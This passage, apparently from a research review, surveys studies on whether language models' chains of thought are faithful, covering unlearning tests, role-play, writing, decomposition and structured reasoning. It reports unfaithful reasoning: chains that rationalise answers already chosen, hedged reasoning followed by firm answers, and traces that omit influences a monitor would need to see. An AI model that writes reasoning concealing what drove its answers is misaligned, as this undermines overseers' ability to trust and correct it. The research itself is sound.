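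Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied early answers without using activations. They defined a model's belief as the probability it gives each option when it answers directly. They measured the strength of that belief by its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n, where pᵢ is the probability of option i and n is the number of options. The entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. With four options, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 0.12, while 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give about 0.92.

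The main analysis used Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model's belief was strong, its chains were shorter, with more argument for the favored option and less text rejecting the others. The chain also usually supported the answer the model would have given without it. Similar patterns appeared in other models and datasets.

Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what they already believe. The correlations could also arise without such a bias, because an easy question produces a confident answer and needs only a short argument.

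A second experiment gives better evidence that belief affects how a model uses its reasoning. The researchers gave one model a chain written by another, on questions where the chain supported a different answer from the one the receiving model gave directly. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral 7B followed chains from OLMo 2 7B in 83% of cases when its own belief was weak, but in only 51% when it was strong. On questions about social situations (SocialIQA), the figures were 70% and 38%. Resisting a wrong chain may be sensible, but the experiment shows that the same kind of text can have much less influence when the model starts out confident.

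Difficulty is again part of the explanation. Without a chain of thought, the three models scored 62% to 71% on CommonsenseQA but only 22% to 29% on algebra, close to the 20% expected from guessing. On algebra, they therefore had few reliable answers for a chain of thought to justify after the fact.

### Removing a step from the model's weights

A model that commits to an answer early may still give its real reasons in the chain, such as the fact that pears float, if that fact is already stored in its weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether an answer draws on the knowledge stated in the chain. Deleting a fact from the chain leaves it in the weights, where the model can still use it. They therefore trained the model to make the step that states the fact less probable, which weakens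 the knowledge behind it. They then asked the original question again, with the same prompt and no chain. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had been using the knowledge in that step.

They repeated this for each step, and counted a chain as faithful if unlearning at least one step changed the answer. To limit side effects, they adjusted only the parts of the network thought to store facts, and penalised changes to the model's other output. MMLU scores fell by at most a few tenths of a point.

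The experiments tested four chat models, each with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, on soft or factual questions. The table gives the average share of chains that counted as faithful under each test. It includes only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain, because post-hoc reasoning is most suspected in those cases.

| Dataset | Unlearning a step (%) | Inserting a mistake in the chain (%) |
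|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 55 | 35 |
| Sports Understanding | 48 | 46 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 46 | 27 |
| StrategyQA (several facts) | 43 | 40 |

In roughly half of the cases where the model didn't need its chain of thought to reach the answer, the chain still seems to have contained knowledge that the answer depended on. The tests differed most on the science questions, where ablation had shown the least reliance on the chain.

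Tutek and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. Unlearning may fail to remove a fact, or the model may have several reasons for the same answer, any one of which is enough. But the figures could also be too high. If a step states the answer outright, making that step less probable may directly lower the probability of the answer, regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

Some of the changed answers may be side effects of unlearning. For Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, unlearning one step changed about 4% of the answers to other questions in the dataset. At that rate, with about five steps per chain, side effects alone would change the answer at least once for roughly 20% of chains. The researchers measured 31%. The 20% estimate may be too high, because some of the other questions depended on the same facts.

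The team also asked people how well 100 individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings hardly correlated with the effect of unlearning those steps (r = 0.15), which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. All four datasets consist of questions in ordinary language, which the researchers chose because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. The results therefore can't show whether stated reasons match a model's knowledge more often on soft tasks than on symbolic ones.

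## Moral judgement, dialogue and creative writing

Ablation tests are hard to apply to open-ended tasks, because two stories written from the same plan will differ anyway. Hao and colleagues could check their lists for an item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein, but few open-ended tasks have such a stable answer.

Perhaps for this reason, research on judgement, dialogue and fiction tends to measure whether reasoning improves the output, which doesn't establish whether the output depends on the reasoning. A model may write better stories after thinking because its plan guided the text, or because the training that taught it to think also improved its prose. Quality scores are even weaker evidence of whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the output, since a model can write a good story while following a plan that omits those influences.

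### Moral and emotional judgement

In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) asked six models to label short texts with emotions or with moral concerns such as loyalty and authority. Readers can reasonably disagree about these labels, and one text may have several. The prompt contained up to 15 worked examples, each with reasoning written by an expert. In some runs, the researchers paired the example texts with reasoning written for other texts.

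Scrambling the examples made little difference to the more capable models. With unscrambled examples, Llama 3 and the GPT models gave answers closer to the ones they gave with scrambled examples than to the human labels. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that these models rely on their priors, the expectations about a task that they bring from training. Written reasoning improved accuracy mainly in smaller models.

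The researchers changed the reasoning in the examples, not the chain that the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the model relies on its own reasoning. A model could ignore the reasoning in the examples and still depend on its own. Their manual check of the chains comes closer to measuring reliance. With proper examples, GPT-4o mini's moral labels followed from its reasoning 87% of the time. With scrambled examples, 81% of its chains were still reasonable, but the labels followed from them only 48% of the time. Something other than the written reasoning seems to have determined many of those labels. However, the labels in the scrambled examples didn't follow from the reasoning either, and the model may have copied that pattern.

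More recent evidence comes from *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 345 dilemmas with serious consequences, such as a doctor allocating a kidney when a close friend is among the patients. For each dilemma, a model reads a description of a character's values and decides whether that character would find a certain action acceptable. It can answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and "ambiguous" is correct when the character gives both sides equal weight. The answers can be checked because the model has to judge what the character would think rather than what is right.

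GPT-5 was correct 95% of the time when the character saw both sides but favoured one, and only 24% of the time when the character was evenly torn. For DeepSeek-3.1, the figures were 97% and 12%. A Mistral model without a thinking mode did best on the evenly balanced cases, at 63%.

Lee and colleagues found two patterns in the reasoning that led to wrong answers. In early commitment, the chain favours one side before properly examining the other. In overcommitment, it then continues to favour that side. Successful chains contained less verification and less working backwards from a goal than unsuccessful ones, although both help in mathematics.

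Early commitment resembles the early answers that probes detect in a model's activations, but Lee and colleagues studied only the text of the chains. They also defined both patterns as attachment to an incorrect judgement, so their association with failure is partly true by definition. A chain that states a judgement in its first line may accurately report one the model had already formed.

Lee and colleagues' examples of hedging are better evidence of unfaithful reasoning. In one dilemma, Carole will lose her job unless someone debits a customer's account without consent. Qwen3-32B weighed the customer's consent against Carole's job. It wrote that the answer might be no, but that the character might see the debit as "a necessary evil". It then answered "no", when the correct answer was "ambiguous". A reader who had only the chain could not have predicted that answer, so the chain fails Jia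 and colleagues' sufficiency condition. Random sampling doesn't explain the mismatch, because the model always chose its most probable next token. Lee and colleagues often saw firm answers after hedged reasoning in Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-3.1, while Claude 4 Sonnet's wording closely matched its answers.

### Dialogue and role-play

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, argue that reasoning models in role-play lose track of the character while working on the task, and that their formal style of thinking makes the replies stiff. They instructed a large reasoning model to think from the character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the results. They then trained the fine-tuned model to prefer factual reasoning in analytical scenes and more vivid reasoning in emotional ones. It averaged 3.69 on CharacterBench, a role-play benchmark,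 compared with 3.57 for a model fine-tuned on ordinary reasoning traces.

One of their comparisons bears on how much the model relies on its reasoning traces. When they made the model trained on ordinary traces reply without thinking, its average score fell only from 3.57 to 3.49. A model trained on the original dialogues, without traces, scored 3.19. The trace-trained model therefore kept about four-fifths of its gain when it wrote no trace. Much of that gain may have come from the stronger model's replies, which were also in the training data.

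The average changed little, but some individual scores changed more, in both directions. On SocialBench, a mostly multiple-choice test of social understanding, removing the model's thinking lowered its score for understanding situations from 43.8 to 30.4 but raised its score for detecting humour and sarcasm from 67.7 to 75.0. The model's answers therefore depended on its thinking in some tasks, and the thinking sometimes made them worse.

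Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the traces for coherence, relevance to the role and whether they led to a suitable reply. These ratings measure how plausible the traces are, because GPT-4o could only read the text.

Thinking in character also makes it harder for a trace to disclose why the model replied as it did. In one of their examples, the model plays an arrogant, profit-driven shop owner who threatens an employee. A trace in the owner's voice might attribute the threat to wounded pride, when the model wrote it because the prompt describes an arrogant man. The trace could still guide the reply, but it is part of the fiction, so a monitor can't treat it as the model's account of its own behaviour.

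A model can also lose its assigned role completely. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. In one conversation, the model acting for the customer accepted a room and then told the hotel, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" Such reversals occurred in 32.8% of conversations with reasoning models and 37.7% with non-reasoning models. The rate was almost the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort (32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%).

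Shekkizhar and colleagues then read the reasoning of four models. It rarely mentioned the assigned role, and often seemed to rationalise decisions that the model had already made in some other way. They did not test this impression by editing the reasoning or examining activations. The o3 and Gemini traces they quote also look like the summaries that OpenAI and Google provide in place of the full chain, so the summaries could have left out a check on the role.

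One of their remedies gives some indirect evidence of reliance. When they required a reply format with a short description of the agent's role before its message, the rate of role loss fell to 9%. The description seems to have influenced the message, whereas much longer reasoning that ignored the role did little to prevent role loss. The improvement is smaller than it looks because this test left out the Gemini models, one of which, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had lost its role in 64–73% of conversations.

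### Planning and revising a text

The mild improvement that Sprague and colleagues saw from planning came from BiGGen Bench, a set of free-form tasks that a language model grades.

In an earlier experiment, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 four unrelated sentences and asked for a four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of them. GPT-4 also graded the passages for coherence on a ten-point scale. They averaged 6.19 when the model wrote directly, 6.93 when it wrote a plan first, and 7.56 when it wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from it and voted again. Human readers compared the last two methods on 100 pairs of passages. They preferred the five-plan method in 41 pairs and the single plan in 21, and saw little difference in 38. The result suggests that better plans lead to better passages, but choosing the best of five passages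 would raise the score even if the plans had no effect.

Thinking modes have brought similarly modest gains. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, compared models with and without thinking on two writing benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | WritingBench, without and with thinking | HelloBench, without and with thinking | AIME 2025 mathematics, without and with thinking |
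|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| DeepSeek (V3.1 and R1) | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

The Qwen3-8B row compares one model with itself, but the other two rows compare separately trained models, so differences in training may have affected their results.

Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the kinds of thinking in the chains. In mathematics, verification and backtracking contributed much to correct answers. In writing, the chains consisted mostly of setting subgoals, with hardly any verification or backtracking. This may explain the small gains, but the plans could still have influenced the stories, since a plan can determine a story's plot without making the story better.

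To teach models to revise, Liu and colleagues built training examples with a writer model and a judge model. The writer produced a draft, and the judge scored and criticised it. The writer then rewrote the criticism as its own thought, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and used that thought to write a new draft. The team kept only revisions that raised the score.

In these examples, the reflection influenced the next draft because the writer model had it in context. But the reflection presents the judge's criticism as the writer's own discovery. A model trained on such examples therefore learns from chains that satisfy reliance but not disclosure.

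Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning as well as the finished text. Each reflection earned +1 if it identified a real problem, it proposed a suitable revision, and the final text made that revision. Otherwise it earned −1. The third condition checks whether the text matches the plan, although a match doesn't prove that the plan caused the text. On their own measure of these three conditions, the score for writing tasks rose from 0.586 after fine-tuning to 0.660 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.805 with the added reward. Some rise was to be expected, since the reward used the same criteria.

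The full training raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 83.8. The benchmark can therefore detect large improvements, so an insensitive judge is probably not the only reason ordinary thinking gained so little. Fine-tuning on the examples with their reflections gave 80.7, compared with 76.7 for the same final texts alone, so the reflections were useful as training material. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether editing the trained model's reflections changes its final text.

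### Reasoning reconstructed from a finished text

To train a model to reason about mathematics, a developer can sample many chains of thought and keep those that reach the right answer. Essays and stories have no right answer to check against, but good finished examples are plentiful, so developers often start with a finished text and have a model or a person write the reasoning that might have led to it.

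Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, built 20,000 training examples by searching for reasoning that made a known good text more probable to a language model. *COIG-Writer* (2025) pairs finished Chinese texts with prompts and thought processes reconstructed from them. In both datasets the reasoning was produced after the text, so it doesn't record how anyone wrote the text, though it may still describe the considerations that a good writer would weigh.

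Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tried to measure how strongly the finished answer shapes such reasoning. They argue that it creates a mismatch. Whoever writes the training chain R can see both the question Q and the answer A, but the trained model will have to reason from Q alone. Chains written towards a known answer tend to be confident and direct, with little exploration, and may therefore teach a model to reason as if it already knew where it would end up. The team used three measures of this dependence, which they call anchoring:

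- **Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the chain, leaving out words already in the question and giving rare words more weight.
- **Trajectory anchoring** is the average drop in uncertainty about the chain's next token when the model can see the answer. If the entropy of the next token averages 1.2 bits without the answer and 0.8 bits with it, the anchoring is 0.4 bits.
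- **Probabilistic anchoring** is the fraction of the model's surprise at the answer that the chain removes. If the answer costs 2.0 bits per token given only the question, and 0.8 bits given the question and the chain, the anchoring is (2.0 − 0.8) / 2.0 = 0.6.

They applied these measures to user questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-Max wrote the answers, and a smaller Qwen model then wrote reasoning for each answer under different instructions. The table gives scores rescaled so that chains written without seeing the answer set the low end and the answer itself, used as a chain, sets the high end.

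| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that leads to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap but increased the answer's influence on each token. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who think of a white bear more after being told not to. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it. Their measurements support the increase but not this explanation, which would require evidence from the model's activations.

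Their own method has the model write a skeleton first. The skeleton lists the steps, labels each one (for example "plan", "retrieve", "infer" or "backtrack"), and summarises it without specific results. A summary might be "calculate the ratio", but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. It can still see the answer at both stages, so the reasoning is still written after the fact, but the answer influences its content less.

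Low probabilistic anchoring isn't always a good sign, because an empty chain would also score low. It also seems to conflict with the sufficiency condition of Jia and colleagues, under which a faithful chain should make the answer predictable. The conflict is smaller for long answers, because a chain can make the main points of an essay predictable without making its exact sentences predictable. A chain that predicts the exact wording has probably copied it. Peng and colleagues checked that the skeleton chains still aimed at the same kind of response as the reference answer. The skeleton chains scored 0.989 on this check, compared with 0.994–0.996 for the other methods.

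Models trained on the skeleton chains also did better. Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended responses, after training on ordinary reconstructed reasoning, and 56.3 after training on skeleton chains. It scored 59.5 when the chains came from a larger model that the team had fine-tuned to write them. But all three kinds of training severely reduced its score on competition mathematics, from 70.0 to 33.3, 40.0 and 44.2 respectively. Peng and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the lack of comparable mathematics in the training data. They measured anchoring in the training chains and scores in the trained models, but not whether the trained models' own reasoning was faithful.

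### Testing whether a story depends on its plan

Ablation can work on open-ended output if researchers compare many outputs instead of two. The following example is invented to show how.

A model plans a story about a retired lighthouse keeper who receives a letter from her brother forgiving her for an old quarrel. The plan doesn't specify whether she leaves her island. A researcher changes one element, so that the brother blames her instead, and has the model write 50 stories from each plan. A judge who hasn't seen the plans records whether she leaves in each story. She leaves in 42 of the 50 stories from the original plan and 23 from the altered one.

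Overall, she leaves in 65% of the stories. If the plan made no difference, the standard error of the gap between two batches of 50 would be √(0.65 × 0.35 × 2/50), or about 9.5 points. The observed gap of 38 points is four times as large, so the stories almost certainly depend on what the plan says about the letter. The judge has to look at something the plan leaves open, such as the ending, because checking only whether the brother's letter blames her would mostly show that the model can copy a detail from its plan.

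A researcher who doesn't know in advance what might change can compare whole stories. Suppose a program scores the difference between two stories from 0 to 1. Pairs from the original plan differ by 0.55 on average, pairs from the altered plan by 0.57, and pairs with one story from each plan by 0.62. The effect of the edit is 0.62 − (0.55 + 0.57) / 2 = 0.06. If the researcher compared only one story from each plan, they would find a difference of about 0.62 and might attribute all of it to the edit, although stories from the same plan differ almost as much. To check that 0.06 is more than chance, the researcher can shuffle the 100 stories between the two groups many times and see how often an effect that large appears.

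Two more batches would serve as controls. One would use a reworded version of the original plan, to check that the change in meaning mattered, not just the change in wording. The other would use filler prose of the same length.

Testing whether a model's plan discloses what influenced its story requires adding a known cue to the prompt. Suppose the user mentions disliking sad endings, and the share of happy endings rises from 40% to 70%. The remark must have changed at least 30 of every 100 stories, though no one can tell which ones. If the user's taste appears in only 10 of every 100 plans, then at least 20 of those stories were changed by the remark without their plans mentioning it.

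The nearest real case is that of image generators that write out reasoning before producing an image. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, replaced this reasoning with other text while keeping the prompt, settings and random seed the same. Their prompts describe something without naming it, and a judge model scored each image from 0 to 2 against a reference explanation. With no reasoning, BAGEL, the main generator they tested, averaged 0.87 on 215 prompts. The table shows how much each replacement changed the score.

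| Text in place of the reasoning | Average words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant advice on photography | 139 | −0.05 |
| The generator's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 |
| A sentence from an unrelated language model | 30 | +0.34 |
| The benchmark's reference description | 37 | +0.64 |

The filler result shows that not just any extra text improves the image. The images clearly depend on the content of the reasoning, even when it is wrong. Given a prompt about "a bird embodying French heritage", the generator wrongly concluded that it should draw a spaniel in a palace, and did so. Yet one sentence from another model worked about as well as the generator's own much longer reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the passage helps by identifying what to draw. Where the generator already drew the right thing without reasoning, its own reasoning changed the score by −0.07, which is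 within the margin of error.

The researchers found the same pattern in two other systems. In one, a language model writes a plan for an image generator whose text encoder reads only the first 77 tokens. When they cut the plans off at that limit, 272 of 286 images stayed identical in every byte, so the rest of the plan could not have affected those images.

These prompts are only partly open-ended because each has a right answer, and the judge measured how well the image matched that answer, not how much the image changed. When Xu and colleagues edited individual details in the plans, only colour reliably appeared in the image as written. But the generators had the same difficulty when the researchers put those details in the user's prompt, so the problem was their ability to draw them. A story might likewise ignore part of its plan because the model can't carry it out, so a failure to follow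 a plan needs careful interpretation.

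## Decomposition and structured prompting

After a model writes a chain of thought, it still has the question in its context, so it can bypass the chain when it answers. Li and colleagues conclude that this happened in the logic problems where they found right answers after wrong chains. In one problem, the chain left out the statement that round, quiet things are not blue, and the model apparently took it from the question instead.

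Structured methods try to prevent this. Some give the last step to a program that has no access to the question, and others split the question into parts that the model answers without access to the whole question.

### Translating the question into a program

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, translate each question into a program with comments. Ordinary software then ran the program to get the answer. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, Codex first wrote questions about the density of a pear and of water, and answered them in plain language. It then wrote these answers as statements in Datalog, a logic programming language, and the Datalog interpreter derived that the pear would not sink.

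The answer depends on the program by construction, because the interpreter uses nothing else. Lyu and colleagues claim no such guarantee for the translation, which they describe as opaque. In the pear example, the model supplied both densities before the interpreter ran. If the model had already reached the answer "no", it could have chosen a density that made the interpreter return "no". On a commonsense question, the guarantee may therefore cover only the easy part, which is running the program.

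The guarantee also doesn't cover the comments, because the software doesn't execute them and nothing forces them to match the code. A reader who can't follow Datalog has to rely on the comments.

The table compares accuracy with an ordinary chain and with a program, when the model always chose its most probable next token.

| Dataset | Content | Ordinary chain (%) | Program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
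| GSM8K | School mathematics | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| CLUTRR | Working out family relationships from a story | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Date Understanding | Inferring a date from context | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 72.5 | 63.0 |

Programs helped most where the answer had to be computed. On StrategyQA, accuracy with programs fell slightly below the 63.9% that the model scored with no reasoning. Lyu and colleagues looked at questions that the ordinary chain got right and the program got wrong. Syntax errors caused 29% of these failures, and irrelevant sub-questions caused 17%. They suggest that Codex had seen little Datalog in training, and that many StrategyQA questions are hard because they require facts that a solver can't supply.

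They also asked people to check programs that had given correct answers. On StrategyQA, the raters judged only 66.7% of these programs completely correct, although the raters were sometimes wrong. One program correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but it derived that answer from the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

*Logic-LM* (2023) uses a similar method and describes the reasoning as faithful if the model has formulated the problem correctly. Correct formulation is necessary for correctness but not for faithfulness, because the solver still computes its answer from the program when the model has mistranslated the problem.

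Later systems are mostly designed to make the translation more reliable. *SymbolLKG* (2026) returns the solver's error messages to the model, which rewrites the code until it runs or time runs out. The paper calls the output a "rigorous formal proof", but the solver gives no error message if a program misstates the question and still runs. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the logical constraints when the model may have mistranslated them or when the question has no unique answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), small translation errors can badly distort the result, and translation can lose information needed to solve the problem.

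### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary language throughout. In its main method, factored decomposition, the model splits a question into sub-questions and answers each one in a new context that contains only that sub-question.

Suppose a user asks, "Someone leaves a tub of ice cream in a car parked in the sun and watches a two-hour film. Will it still be frozen afterwards?" The user adds that they think the answer is yes. In this invented example, the procedure would run as follows:

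1. **Decomposition**: The model reads the question and the remark, and lists sub-questions with gaps for answers it doesn't have yet. How hot does a car get in the sun? How long does a tub of ice cream take to melt at [answer 1]? Is [answer 2] more than two hours?
2. **First sub-answer**: In a new context, the model sees only the sub-question about the car and answers "about 50 °C".
3. **Updating**: The model fills the gap and asks how long a tub of ice cream takes to melt at 50 °C. A new context returns "less than an hour". Another new context confirms that this is not more than two hours.
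4. **Recomposition**: The model reads the original question again, together with all the sub-questions and sub-answers, and answers "no".

The contexts that produce the sub-answers don't contain the user's remark, so it can influence them only through the wording of the sub-questions.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary chain-of-thought and with chain-of-thought decomposition, in which the model also writes sub-questions and answers, but in a single context. They used a chat model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four non-mathematical datasets. One of these, HotpotQA, was limited to yes-or-no questions and requires the model to combine several facts. In the direct condition, the model saw worked examples without reasoning.

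| Measure | Direct answer | Ordinary chain | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| Accuracy, StrategyQA (%) | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| Accuracy, OpenBookQA (%) | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Accuracy, TruthfulQA (%) | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Accuracy, average (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
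| Sensitivity to truncation (0–100) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when "A" is right in every worked example (points) | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Factored decomposition scored best on every faithfulness measure, but kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. On OpenBookQA, it was less accurate than answering directly.

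The truncation and mistake tests, adapted from Lanham and colleagues, suggest that answers relied more on decomposed reasoning. Two details of the method weaken this evidence. In the recomposition prompt, but not in the prompts for the other two methods, the researchers told the model that the sub-answers were definitely correct and that it should defer to them entirely. This could explain part of factored decomposition's lead, though not the rise from 9.6% to 28.7% when the model decomposed the question in one context. That rise may partly reflect where the researchers inserted mistakes. In decomposed reasoning, they always corrupted the answer to a sub-question, which later steps are likely to use, whereas in an ordinary chain they could corrupt a passing remark.

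When the user suggested an answer, chain-of-thought decomposition made the model more susceptible to the suggestion than an ordinary chain of thought did, even though the model's answers seemed to depend more on the written steps. Factored decomposition reduced the suggestion's influence but didn't improve disclosure, since Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention the suggestion under any method.

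Further tests on philosophy, politics and language technology show why a smaller influence isn't always evidence of faithfulness. The user described their own views before asking a question, and an unbiased model should have disagreed with them about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with an ordinary chain. But here its reasoning openly included what the user would want to hear. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think factored decomposition helped mainly because the sub-questions left out who the user was.

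### Whether models follow their own structures

Developers now often ask a model to fill in a checklist or marking scheme before it decides, so that a person can correct the structure and thereby correct the decision. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether such corrections work. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule C turns the structure M into a decision Y, so that every edit to the structure has one right result. They defined two measures:

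- **Consistency**: the share of cases where C(M) = Y, meaning that the model's decision follows from its own structure.
- **Strong faithfulness**: the share of cases where C(M) = Y and also C(M\*) = Y\*. Here M\* is the edited structure, and Y\* is the decision the model makes after reading it.

Suppose a model marks a chemistry answer using three items worth 2, 1 and 1 points. It ticks the first two and gives a score of 3, which is consistent. A teacher then unticks the first item, so the score should fall to 1. If the model still gives 3, it fails the second condition.

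The table gives averages over 12 chat models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, calculated from the results for each model.

| Task | Structure | Consistency (%) | Strong faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers (RiceChem) | Weighted marking scheme | 63 | 46 |
| Fact-checking claims (AVeriTeC) | Answers to yes-or-no sub-questions | 70 | 46 |
| Checking statements against a table (TabFact) | Database query | 29 | 22 |
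| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | Record of each variable's value | 46 | 23 |

On the programming task, which is purely symbolic, about half of the answers that had matched the model's own record no longer matched it after the edit. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did especially badly. It was consistent 74% of the time but strongly faithful only 16% of the time, presumably because it could compute the output from the program itself. On the marking task, where models had to add up the items to get the score, it was consistent 83% of the time and strongly faithful 70% of the time. As in the box task that Xin studied, models followed the written record more reliably when they had no other good way to get the answer.

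A model may ignore a false entry only because doing so makes a correct answer more likely, and the standard prompt didn't warn that the structure might have been edited. But Somov and colleagues also corrected structures that the model had got wrong, and models generally followed these corrections less often than they followed new errors. This is a problem for a teacher who wants to correct a marking scheme. The difference may partly arise because the corrected cases were ones that the model had already misjudged.

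When the researchers had the model pass its structure to a tool that applied the rule, the gap between the two measures mostly fell below three percentage points. They conclude that most of the gap came from the difficulty of applying the rule. But when discussing the programming task, they say that strong models were bypassing the record, which suggests a different cause. The tool result doesn't show which cause explains the gap, because using the tool removes both problems. The model only has to copy the structure, and software applies the rule, as in the method of Lyu and colleagues.

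Instructions helped much less. When Somov and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that the structure was the ultimate truth, strong faithfulness rose from 52% to 63% on marking but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. They then trained the model to prefer answers that followed an edited structure over answers that ignored the edit. This raised strong faithfulness on marking to 73%. On fact-checking, it raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and the consistency of answers with the model's own structure from 72% to 93%, but strong faithfulness, which requires answers to follow an edited structure, stayed at about 30%.

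Other attempts to make the answer depend on the chain without an outside solver have also had modest results. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports limited gains from putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and editing activations. It counts a chain as more faithful if the model moves towards its final answer as it reads more of the steps, so these gains are only in how much the model relies on the chain. Li and colleagues had the model answer first, used the information in that answer to prompt a new chain, and then took a weighted vote among the results. They report improvements of up to 5.6% in faithfulness and 2.4% in accuracy. Their method may produce a more complete chain, but the model sees an answer before writing that chain.

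### Reasoning written as a graph

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to write a computational graph instead of a chain of thought. For the problem about Roger's tennis balls, the graph would have nodes for the numbers 5, 2 and 3, one node that multiplies 2 by 3, and another that adds the result to 5. Software runs the graph to get the answer. Training consisted of fine-tuning on example graphs, then reinforcement learning that rewarded valid graphs, correct results and overlap with a reference graph.

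This method had the best average accuracy of those tested on four of the five datasets. On ProofWriter, which asks for proofs from stated facts and rules, it reached 61%, compared with 48% for fine-tuning on ordinary chains. But on competition mathematics it reached only 19%, compared with 61% for reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that models had memorised some of those problems along with solutions written in ordinary prose.

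They also had the models write an answer after the graph, with an extra reward when the answer matched the graph's result. They then applied the test from *Breaking the Chain*. Strong faithfulness averaged 48% on a set of generated arithmetic problems, 40% on competition mathematics and 52% on ProofWriter. These rates were higher than with fine-tuning alone, but the models still failed the test about half the time, even on symbolic tasks and with a reward for agreement.

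GSM8k+ keeps the problems from GSM8K but redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately for each problem, and states the new definitions in the prompt. Qwen3-4B wrote graphs that gave the right result 44% of the time, but its own written answer was right only 0.2% of the time. In 42% of cases, the written answer was correct for the original GSM8K problem.

Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the original answers and ignored its graph. The model may instead have followed its graph but used ordinary arithmetic, which would also produce the original answer because the graphs have the same structure in both versions of a problem. It would then reach that answer about as often as it got the graph right, which fits the figures of 44% and 42%. Researchers could separate the two explanations by editing the graph and checking whether the written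 answer changes as ordinary arithmetic predicts.

### Questions without an agreed structure

Structured methods make it harder for a model to bypass its reasoning, but they don't control how the model sets up the problem. In the ice cream example, the model reads the user's remark before it chooses the sub-questions, so it might ask how long ice cream stays frozen in an insulated bag, although the question mentions no bag. In a separate context, the model would honestly answer "about three hours", and it would then conclude that the ice cream is still frozen. The final answer would depend on the sub-answers, and each sub-answer would be reasonable, but nothing in the text would reveal that the user's remark had influenced the choice of sub-questions.

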